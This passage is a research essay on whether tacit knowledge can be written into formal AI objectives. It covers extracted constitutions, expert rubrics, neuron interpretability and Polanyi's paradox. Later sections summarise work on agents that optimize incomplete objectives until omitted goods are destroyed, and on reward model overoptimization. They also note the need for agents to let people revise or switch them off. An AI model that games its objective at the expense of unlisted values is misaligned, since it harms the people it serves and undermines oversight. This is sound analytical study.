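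Even a perfect list of principles could not predict every choice, because the four judges sometimes split evenly and Findeis and colleagues broke these ties at random. The method itself also loses information. The researchers tested it on 30 choices they had made up from three simple rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Nothing about these choices was tacit, yet when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the constitutions and applied them to the same 30 choices, it reproduced only 86.7% on average. So when a constitution gets a third of people's real choices wrong, much of the shortfall may not come from tacit knowledge.

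A recovered principle can also predict people's choices without being their reason. In AlpacaEval, a principle that favoured numbered lists was right 73% of the time, though it applied to only 12% of the pairs. In two other collections of choices, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a principle that favoured "overly lengthy" answers was right about 57% of the time when it applied. Few people would say they chose an answer because it was too long. They may have valued the extra information in longer answers, or the length may have impressed them without their noticing. Findeis and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish such explanations, and that quite different constitutions may predict the same choices equally well.

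Asking people for their reasons does not solve this problem. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared what participants said influenced their decisions with a statistical model of those decisions. The mismatch was greatest among the people who responded most consistently. They relied on very few features of each case but named relatively more as important. They put extra things in, unlike the surgeons who taught colonoscopy, who left things out. However, a model of their past decisions cannot rule out that they would have used the other features in cases that never came up.

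The principles also depend on whose choices they come from. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly people's choices favoured various traits, with zero meaning no preference. Politeness scored 0.14 and 0.15 in two collections of choices but only 0.01 in a third. All three favoured longer answers, to different degrees. So a list of principles recovered from one group's choices could mislead someone writing for another group.

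Other researchers train a model on people's choices and then look for readable parts inside it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a model with too many internal features for anyone to interpret them all by hand, so its developers collected the texts that activated each feature and had GPT-4o describe what they had in common. One feature responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. In *What's in my human feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues also looked for interpretable descriptions of people's choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) covers both expressing and editing in ordinary language what a preference model has inferred.

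These descriptions are often brief. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the features that matter most when a model judges whether an answer is truthful, and one is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". The label shows that the model responds to falsehood, but not how it detects a false remark. Someone making the same judgement by hand would still have to know which remarks were untrue.

Even so, these methods are cheap. Findeis and colleagues put the cost of one run on the AlpacaEval choices at about $2.20, whereas Sullivan and colleagues needed about 30 hours for their structured interviews about a colonoscopy. People who would never pay for such interviews could afford to look for principles in decisions they have already recorded. They would get only a partial account, though that is more than many of them have now.

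### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can also write the criteria themselves. A rubric is a list of criteria that a human or a model applies when grading work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and researchers now use them to test and train AI models on tasks that have no single correct answer.

HealthBench tests how well language models respond in 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the rubrics. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third lower. They also remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for information they needed. The physicians' criteria exposed these weaknesses, so physicians had evidently put into words much of what they look for in medical advice.

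*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving a score. Each criterion has a weight, and the score combines the weighted results. A rubric for a briefing note might give 3 points for recommending a decision, 2 for explaining the main risk and 1 for stating the cost. A note that recommended a decision and stated the cost but didn't explain the main risk would score 4 out of 6.

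Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking an answer against a known solution is a special case of this, a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1. A program can decide whether the answer matches, but a person or, more often, a language model has to judge whether a note explains the main risk. The score then looks like a formal objective because a program adds up the points, even though the points come from a learned judgement.

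The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues describe are also specific to each question. This makes the criteria easier to write, because a physician can specify that an answer about a particular patient's chest pain should tell the patient to call an ambulance. But those criteria don't show what to look for in an answer about a rash. The physician has written down how to grade answers to one question, but not how to write a good list of criteria for the next. A hospital with a thousand questions would need a thousand lists, or a more general rubric that left more to the grader's judgement.

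*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that training on both rubrics and checkable answers worked better than training on either alone. Even in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, some researchers add criteria that penalise faulty steps, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, apply rubrics to AI agents with guidance from experts. "Dense" rewards give an agent frequent feedback during a task instead of a single score at the end. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) aims to exploit the gap between producing good work and checking it. The bicycle robot's designers had relied on a similar gap, since they could define falling over but could not say how to avoid it.

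### A criterion that says "appropriate"

Many criteria contain a word, such as "appropriate", that graders must use their own judgement to apply. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), researchers asked online workers to choose between two AI-generated answers, considering how helpful each was and how well it met a criterion called verbosity, defined as "how appropriate the length and level of detail is".

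The instructions add that an answer should be neither so short that it is unhelpful nor "unnecessarily long or repetitive". But workers can only tell that an answer is unnecessarily long if they already have a sense of what length is appropriate. The criterion names this judgement without explaining how to make it, just as the surgeons' list said to judge how far to push the instrument but not how to judge it.

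The researchers also told the workers to give each criterion a weight of 0.7071 when the two conflicted. Because the weights are equal, their exact value doesn't affect the comparison. A worker who finds one answer slightly more helpful and the other slightly better in length still has to decide which difference is bigger. Three workers judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority's choice.

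The researchers could have replaced "appropriate" with a limit of, say, 150 to 250 words, which a program could check. But someone who asks whether a shop is open on Sunday needs only a word or two, while someone who asks how to contest a will may need several pages. Separate limits for different kinds of question would help, but somebody would then have to decide which kind each question was. Or the researchers could have shown the workers some answers of a suitable length and relied on them to continue in the same way.

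The criterion is still useful because it directs the grader's attention to length, and most people will agree that six paragraphs about Sunday opening are too many. In harder cases, the result will depend on who applies it. A worker with no medical training might welcome a thorough answer about chest pain, while a physician might reject it because it doesn't advise calling an ambulance until the third paragraph.

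### Measuring what a rubric leaves out

Comparing grades based on a rubric with experts' own judgements gives a rough estimate of how much the rubric leaves unstated. Suppose two physicians judge whether 100 answers are acceptable without using a rubric, and agree on 80. A language model then grades the same answers with a rubric and agrees with each physician on 70. Because the physicians do not always agree with each other, the model's agreement should be compared with their 80% rather than with 100%. The ten-point gap is a rough measure of what the physicians share but the rubric does not convey.

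The gap could have other causes. The model might misapply a clear criterion, or the rubric might give a minor point too much weight. The physicians might also share a habit that the rubric's author was right to omit, such as favouring longer answers. The method itself may also cause some of the loss, as it did with the cats and the ice cream, even though the whole judgement there consisted of three short rules.

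To find out whether the model or the rubric is at fault, researchers could ask a third physician to apply the rubric strictly. If this physician also falls short of the others, the criteria are probably incomplete. If not, the model may be a poor grader. But the physician might fill in missing criteria from experience without noticing, much as mathematicians read past a wrong symbol in a proof. It would be better to have an intelligent person with no medical training apply the rubric as well.

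A small gap can be misleading too. If the physicians also grade with the rubric, all the graders will ignore whatever it omits, and they may agree closely while missing something important. Agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every answer is acceptable. If a physician accepts 95 answers out of 100, a grader that accepts everything will agree with the physician 95% of the time. A grader may also agree with the majority of several physicians more often than the physicians agree with one another, because the majority's judgement varies less than any one physician's.

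Findeis and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison between learned judgement and a written summary. On the original choices, GPT-4o agreed with people 72.6% of the time when it used its own judgement and 68.5% when it followed a constitution. They suggest that it focused on the constitution's few principles and neglected its own more nuanced understanding. The four-point drop is fewer than three of the 65 pairs in each test, so its exact size means little, but it shows how a written list can make a good judge slightly worse.

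### Reading single neurons

All these methods depend on how well people can find and describe what a model has learned, and the tools for doing so changed noticeably in the autumn of 2026. A neural network is made of many simple units, called neurons, which become more or less active depending on their input. For years researchers thought it was hopeless to study most neurons individually, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron that responded to pictures of both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

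The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. The preference models with labelled features used this technique.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change to the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were. So whether people can read a network depends partly on how engineers build it, and failing to read one does not prove that what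 it has learned can't be described.

Other researchers have found single neurons more useful than expected. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers could describe a model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with an autoencoder's features. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that people could describe neurons concisely and predict their activity.

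The same month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it active. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron, for example, promotes the word "John" both in a text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active did not mention John. Researchers who looked only at the inputs could easily have concluded that the neuron mixed two unrelated topics, although its output is simple to describe.

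It is less clear how far readable neurons make the whole model readable. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a language model they tested, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 models, yet the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each word or part of a word. A full account of how a large model reaches one verdict could therefore be very long even if every line were clear, like the 43 million lines of the classification proof. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies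 can tell whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished models, though some of the findings probably do.

In a second Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to use for detecting harmful text. They selected neurons by descriptions of what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without training a detector on labelled examples. The neurons generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The examples evidently contained something useful that the descriptions had missed.

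## Which kind of tacitness the case against formal objectives needs

The shortcomings of written descriptions seem to confirm an old suspicion that anyone who writes down a goal for an AI agent will leave out something important. The suspicion rests on an argument with three steps:

1. Good open-ended work depends on tacit knowledge.
2. Nobody can write tacit knowledge into a formal objective.
3. So no formal objective captures what makes open-ended work good.

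Step 1 could mean that people need tacit knowledge to do the work or that they need it to recognise good work. The argument requires the second meaning. Balancing a bicycle takes tacit knowledge, but the designers of the bicycle robot could still write a formula that rewarded staying upright. A briefing note is different, because an official may need years of experience just to tell which notes will help a minister.

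According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), Hubert Dreyfus similarly argued that computers could never drive cars because driving relies on skills that nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues that tacit knowledge is impossible to write down even in principle. Both arguments are about performing a task, not stating its goal. But judging work is also a skill, so the same reasons would apply to it.

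Researchers who study AI objectives can reach much the same conclusion without mentioning tacit knowledge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) write in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that it is "impractical, if not impossible" to give an autonomous agent a complete specification of what people want. The difference between impractical and impossible matters a great deal for step 2.

### Polanyi's paradox in the labour market

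Economists have a version of the argument. In 2014 the labour economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the fact that people do many tasks without being able to state the rules they follow. Programmers needed those rules to automate a task, which helped to explain why computers had taken over much bookkeeping and repetitive factory work but little hotel cleaning or people management.

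John Danaher reconstructed the argument step by step in 2015 for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology. Autor saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers could simplify a machine's surroundings so that it needed less judgement, as they do in warehouses built for robots, or they could let the machine learn from examples. He thought both were more limited in practice than many people supposed.

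Learning from examples turned out to be far less limited than that. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, writes in *Communications of the ACM* that AI researchers went from giving computers tasks that people could explain to having them learn tasks for which people had only tacit knowledge. Autor himself now uses Polanyi's distinction to distinguish AI from older software. In his March 2026 lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he describes traditional computing as carrying out codifiable tasks by following rules (Autor, 2026). Another economist, Talamàs (2026), writes more bluntly in *Transformative AI and Firms* that AI lets machines go beyond the "codifiability constraint".

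Some jobs have already changed as a result. In an interview for Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, Autor said that medical transcription had more or less disappeared as an occupation and that translation had changed very quickly. Translators could never have listed all the rules they followed, but machine translation didn't require such a list.

People still invoke the paradox. In August 2026, MIT SHASS's *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* drew attention to a Forbes article that used it to explain why AI could not match executives' intuition. The Brookings commentary *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* argues that generative AI cannot capture tacit knowledge because developers build it from past documented data. But documents often contain the results of tacit knowledge even when they don't explain it. GPT-4o,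 for example, found things in the expert tutors' replies to their pupils that the tutors had not mentioned in interviews.

Autor's original point holds for programs that people write by hand. Training removed the need to state a method, but a developer still has to give the model an objective. For translation, the objective can be a simple formula that rewards the model for predicting what human translators wrote, because their translations supply the knowledge. Such a formula works less well when people want better results than the examples contain, since somebody then has to say what would count as better.

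### Knowledge that someone else could state

If "tacit" means only that nobody has stated the knowledge yet, step 2 is false, because somebody could write it out. The argument then shows only that writing it out may take more effort or time than is available. If an agent starts work on Monday and a proper list of criteria would take until June, the agent will work from an incomplete list. The official who commissioned the work may have nothing to hide and be able to explain each missing item.

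Step 2 also fails if "tacit" means that the person who has the knowledge cannot state it. In a 2005 abstract, reproduced in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*, Kurt Fenstermacher argued that being unable to explain knowledge does not imply that nobody can represent it formally. Balancing on a bicycle is an example.

Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o, rather than a novice, reply to the pupils. Its replies scored about 0.25 points higher out of ten when it followed the guide drawn from the tutors' conversations than when it followed the framework that expert tutors had developed in interviews. With the guide from the conversations, its replies also scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own. Language models did the scoring, so the lead over the experts may partly reflect a bias that such models share. Still, the comparison between the two guides suggests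 that an observer can sometimes write down more of a skill than the people who have it.

Observers who can explain part of a skill may still be unable to explain the rest. But their success means that an expert's inability to explain the skill is not enough to support step 2. Someone would also have to show that outsiders with recordings, experiments and good models could not explain it either.

### Formulas and criteria

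Step 2 is more likely to hold on Gascoigne and Thornton's view that people can show tacit knowledge in context but cannot codify it in general terms. A program that checks a formal objective can use only the features its designers gave it. Suppose it records a briefing note's length, number of sources and average sentence length, and whether the note opens with a recommendation. Two notes could match on all four features even though one recommends a policy that the minister publicly rejected last week. Any formula that uses only these features, however complicated, must give both notes the same result.

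No formula over a fixed vocabulary of features can capture a distinction that the vocabulary leaves out, but designers can extend the vocabulary. They could add a fifth feature for whether a note contradicts the minister's recent statements, as Biederman and Shiffrar added the shape of the bead to the description of a chick. Another pair of notes might then match on all five features and still differ in quality.

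Fixing the form of a statement in advance can also lose information. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a version of its guide in exactly three steps, to match the framework from the interviews. Novices who used this version still scored 0.46 points below the experts, although the version without the three-step limit had closed the gap.

Written criteria for a competent judge do not have to be limited to a fixed list of features. An official who tells a colleague that a note should not surprise the minister does not have to imagine every possible surprise. The colleague will recognise many of them. Meek notes that Polanyi thought people also say more than they know, because their words can have implications they did not foresee. She adds that good judgement needs freedom, but people can still assess it against standards they can state.

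If criteria of this kind count as formal objectives, step 2 is false for them. But a fixed procedure cannot decide whether a note would surprise a minister unless it includes a person's or a trained model's judgement. The argument therefore succeeds against formulas over a given set of features but has little force against written criteria.

### Knowledge that nobody could ever state

If no person or tool could ever state the knowledge, then step 2 is true almost by definition. The hard part is showing that good work depends on such knowledge. Cheng offers two reasons to think it does.

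One is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a set of human-readable rules completely described what a language model does. Those rules would amount to an expert system, and expert systems, judging by their history, are weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist. But that history covers only the expert systems people actually built, which were tiny compared with what people and machines can write now, such as the 43 million lines of the classification proof. We can infer little from their failure about all possible sets of rules.

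Cheng's other reason comes from a story in the Zhuangzi, an ancient Chinese text, about a cook named Ding who carves an ox with great skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones. That gap depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used and therefore on his earlier wrist angle. Cheng argues that rules cannot capture variables that all depend continuously on one another, and that better recording tools or faster computers would not help.

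Yet physicists routinely write equations for such variables. Polanyi's formula for a balanced turn is one example, and it fits on one line. Any formula only approximates reality, as Cheng would reply, but an objective may not need to be exact, and an approximation can improve. Cheng also concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory describe Ding's skill, but holds that writing it is impossible in practice. That is a much weaker claim than saying the skill can't be written down even in principle.

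Cheng thinks that language models avoid the problem by holding tacit knowledge in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But once training ends, a model is a fixed list of numbers and a program for using them. If it could judge briefing notes as well as an experienced official, it would be a fixed procedure for judging them. People might not be able to read that procedure, and we would normally call it a learned objective because its content came from examples. A computer could still apply it to a new note, which is what people wanted from a formal objective.

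If the knowledge is so deeply tacit that no finite list of symbols or numbers could capture it, then no trained model could capture it either. The argument would rule out every fixed learned objective along with every formula, so it would give no reason to prefer one to the other.

Collins and Thorne might accept that result for some work. They discuss the science of Covid lockdowns, in which advisers had to weigh infections against schooling, the economy and people's willingness to obey. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute, because such judgements vary with moral codes and social circumstances. A model trained on advisers' judgements in March might be out of date by May. The same is true of a formula or a written law, so the problem here is that the objective stays fixed.

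### An agent that optimizes an incomplete list

This would matter little if an incomplete objective were nearly as good as a complete one. People work from incomplete checklists every day, so gaps aren't always harmful. Whether they are depends on what the agent does with the things its objective leaves out.

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because he had not made an exception for food. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the story to introduce a mathematical model of incomplete goals. In the model, an agent acts for a person who wants more of several features of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the agent can increase one feature only by reducing another. The agent's objective includes only some of the features.

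Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every feature that the objective left out will be at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted feature were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the objective, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled yet.

The theorem applies whether the person left the feature out because they forgot it, were too busy to write it down, or could not put it into words. Weak tacitness is therefore enough for the theorem to apply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare incomplete objectives to legal contracts, which are routinely incomplete because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking terms through takes effort.

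An invented example shows how large the harm can be. Suppose that ten goods share a budget of 10 units, and that welfare is the sum of the square roots of the amounts:

W = √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₁₀

The best plan is to give each good 1 unit, so that W = 10. If the objective leaves out the tenth good, the agent gives it nothing and divides the budget among the other nine, which get 10/9 units each. Welfare falls by about 5%, to 9 × √(10/9), or about 9.49. Leaving out five goods would reduce it to about 7.07.

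Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting point. If half the budget had been wasted and the rest split equally among the goods, welfare would have been about 7.07. An agent with the nine-good objective would have raised welfare considerably from there, even though it abandoned the tenth good.

The loss is limited because the worst a good can contribute to a sum of square roots is zero. Logarithms are a better fit for something people cannot do without, such as clean water, because the logarithm of an amount falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. With logarithms, the best plan again gives each good 1 unit, and welfare is 0. Suppose the agent moves 0.1 units a week from the tenth good to the other nine:

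| Weeks | Units left for the tenth good | Welfare with square roots | Welfare with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.999 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 9.95 | −0.21 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 9.76 | −1.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.49 | No lower limit |

With logarithms, the other nine goods together can gain at most about 0.95, so they cannot make up for the loss of the tenth.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Roughly, suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted feature can get bad enough. Then optimizing any incomplete objective eventually takes welfare below any given level. One NeurIPS reviewer summarised the result this way: an agent can do arbitrarily badly if there is an arbitrarily bad region for it to reach.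 The meta-review, which summed up the reviewers' opinions, also recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real settings. Many real objectives are probably closer to the square roots than to the logarithms, and many agents stop long before they have gained the last possible unit.

Learned objectives have a similar weakness. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large model in place of human judges and trained other models to predict its judgments. When they optimized answers to score well with one of these predictors, the predictor's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and later fell. Replacing a formula with a trained model therefore does not remove the weakness, because the model may also leave out something that matters.

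### Revising the objective

The table also shows why it helps to check on an agent early. With square roots, welfare has fallen by only 0.05 after five weeks, when half of the tenth good is gone. Losing the second half lowers welfare by ten times as much. If someone notices the omission in week five and adds the missing good to the objective, the agent can restore equal shares before much harm is done.

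Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to let a person change the objective, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. This does not help if the agent might wreck an omitted feature in an instant for a tiny gain elsewhere, because the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. So they assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted feature only when doing so benefits something in the objective.

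The person should then name the features that currently matter most, measured by how much welfare one more unit of resources would add. In the example, after five weeks, an extra unit adds welfare at a rate of about 0.71 for the tenth good and 0.49 for each of the others. The tenth good should therefore be in the objective, even if one of the others must be removed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each small step chosen this way improves welfare, as long as the agent moves slowly compared with the reviews. The improvement stops once the most important features left out matter as much as those included.

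More surprisingly, if the agent can keep every omitted feature exactly as it is, the person needs to name only two features at a time, the one that currently matters most and the one that matters least. By repeatedly giving up some of the second to get more of the first, the agent approaches the best possible state. In the example, an objective that never mentions more than two of the ten goods at a time would eventually bring welfare to 10.

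In practice, it is hard to make an agent leave alone many things that nobody has listed, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. The person also has to see what has changed and judge what matters most, but tacit knowledge is good for this. A resident who would never have thought to list "the park" among the things that make a town pleasant will notice when the park becomes shabby.

Once people can revise the objective, the kind of tacit knowledge they left out matters again. If they can state the missing item once they see the damage, they can add it to the objective. If they can see only that something has gone wrong, they can stop the agent but cannot tell it what to do instead. They might have to investigate, as physicists did when a laser with a long lead failed to work. If they could never state the item, they would have to keep supervising the agent or rely on examples.

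Revision also comes too late for harm that people cannot undo or do not notice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends videos and articles. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure and could decline for years before anyone traced the cause. Revision also requires the agent to leave people free to change its objective, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat as essential.

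### Each item at some time, but never all at once

If people can add each missing item when they notice it, one might expect them eventually to have a complete objective. This does not follow. Compare two claims, where S(x, t) means that people have stated item x by time t:

- For every item there is a time by which people have stated it: ∀x ∃t S(x, t).
- There is a time by which people have stated every item: ∃t ∀x S(x, t).

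The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa. Someone who counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, at one number a second, will reach a million in under twelve days. They will reach every whole number eventually, but at no point will they have counted all of them.

If a list of tacit items is finite and never changes, and each item eventually becomes explicit, then at some point the whole list will be explicit. So anyone who says that an objective will always be incomplete, although people could state each item in it, has to explain why the list never runs out. One explanation is that a developing science keeps producing new unstated knowledge. Collins and Thorne write that, as sciences develop, "some of what is tacit, but never all of it," becomes explicit. This is compatible with every item eventually becoming explicit.

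The case against relying on a fixed formal objective needs only the claim that whenever people write an objective, something that matters is still missing from it. The missing item can be different each time, so none has to be permanently tacit. Showing that an item is permanently tacit would be much harder, because it would have to be something people could never state.

Even the weaker claim may be false for a particular job. A robot that delivers parcels in one building for an afternoon can go wrong in only a few ways, and its designers might list all the ones that matter. An agent that runs a hospital for ten years will face new treatments, new laws and patients with new expectations, so its objective is much more likely to be incomplete at any given time.

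### What incomplete specifications are good for

Defenders of formal objectives can accept all this and reply that an objective, like a contract, can be useful without stating everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the two and points out that people rely on law and shared culture to fill the gaps in a contract. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if nobody mentioned it. An AI agent would need some equivalent of this background, but its instructions would not have to mention every obstacle.

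A formal condition can also rule out bad results without defining good ones. "Never enter B" is a useful instruction for a delivery robot even if nobody can say what makes a delivery excellent. Similarly, a program can correctly reject briefing notes with unsourced figures and leave the official to judge which of the others is best.

An agent has less reason to take resources from whatever an objective omits if it can fully satisfy that objective. Suppose the objective in the example required at least 1 unit of each of nine goods, instead of maximizing the welfare from them. The agent could meet it with 9 units and would have no reason to take the last unit from the tenth good. It might still waste that unit. Welfare would then be 9 with square roots, but with logarithms it would again have no lower limit, so an essential good needs its own condition.

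People can also split a task and write formal objectives for the parts they can check. In a briefing note, a program can confirm that the costs add up and that each quotation matches its source, while an experienced reader judges the advice. Autor says in the Issues in Science and Technology interview that professional work usually has no single correct answer, but that it matters whether someone gets it approximately right or approximately wrong. Formal checks can catch many badly wrong answers, even if they cannot rank the good ones.

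Kambhampati complains about the opposite mistake, which he calls "Polanyi's revenge." He says researchers have become so used to training systems on data that they neglect knowledge people could simply state. A company that knows its legal spending limit should write it down as a rule rather than hope a model infers it from past invoices.

An agent may still focus too much on the parts of a job that people can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Such a gap would be expected if developers can train models more effectively when a program checks the results. It suggests that formal objectives are powerful where they fit, but also that an agent could become very good at the checkable parts of a job while the rest improved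 more slowly.

This would be a particular problem if the agent's score came only from the checks. An agent that earns points for accurate sums and matching quotations, and none for sound advice, has a reason to spend all its effort on sums and quotations. The advice would then be in the same position as the tenth good. But if the official decides whether the agent has succeeded by judging the advice, and the checks are used only to reject faulty drafts, the agent cannot make up for bad advice with more quotations.
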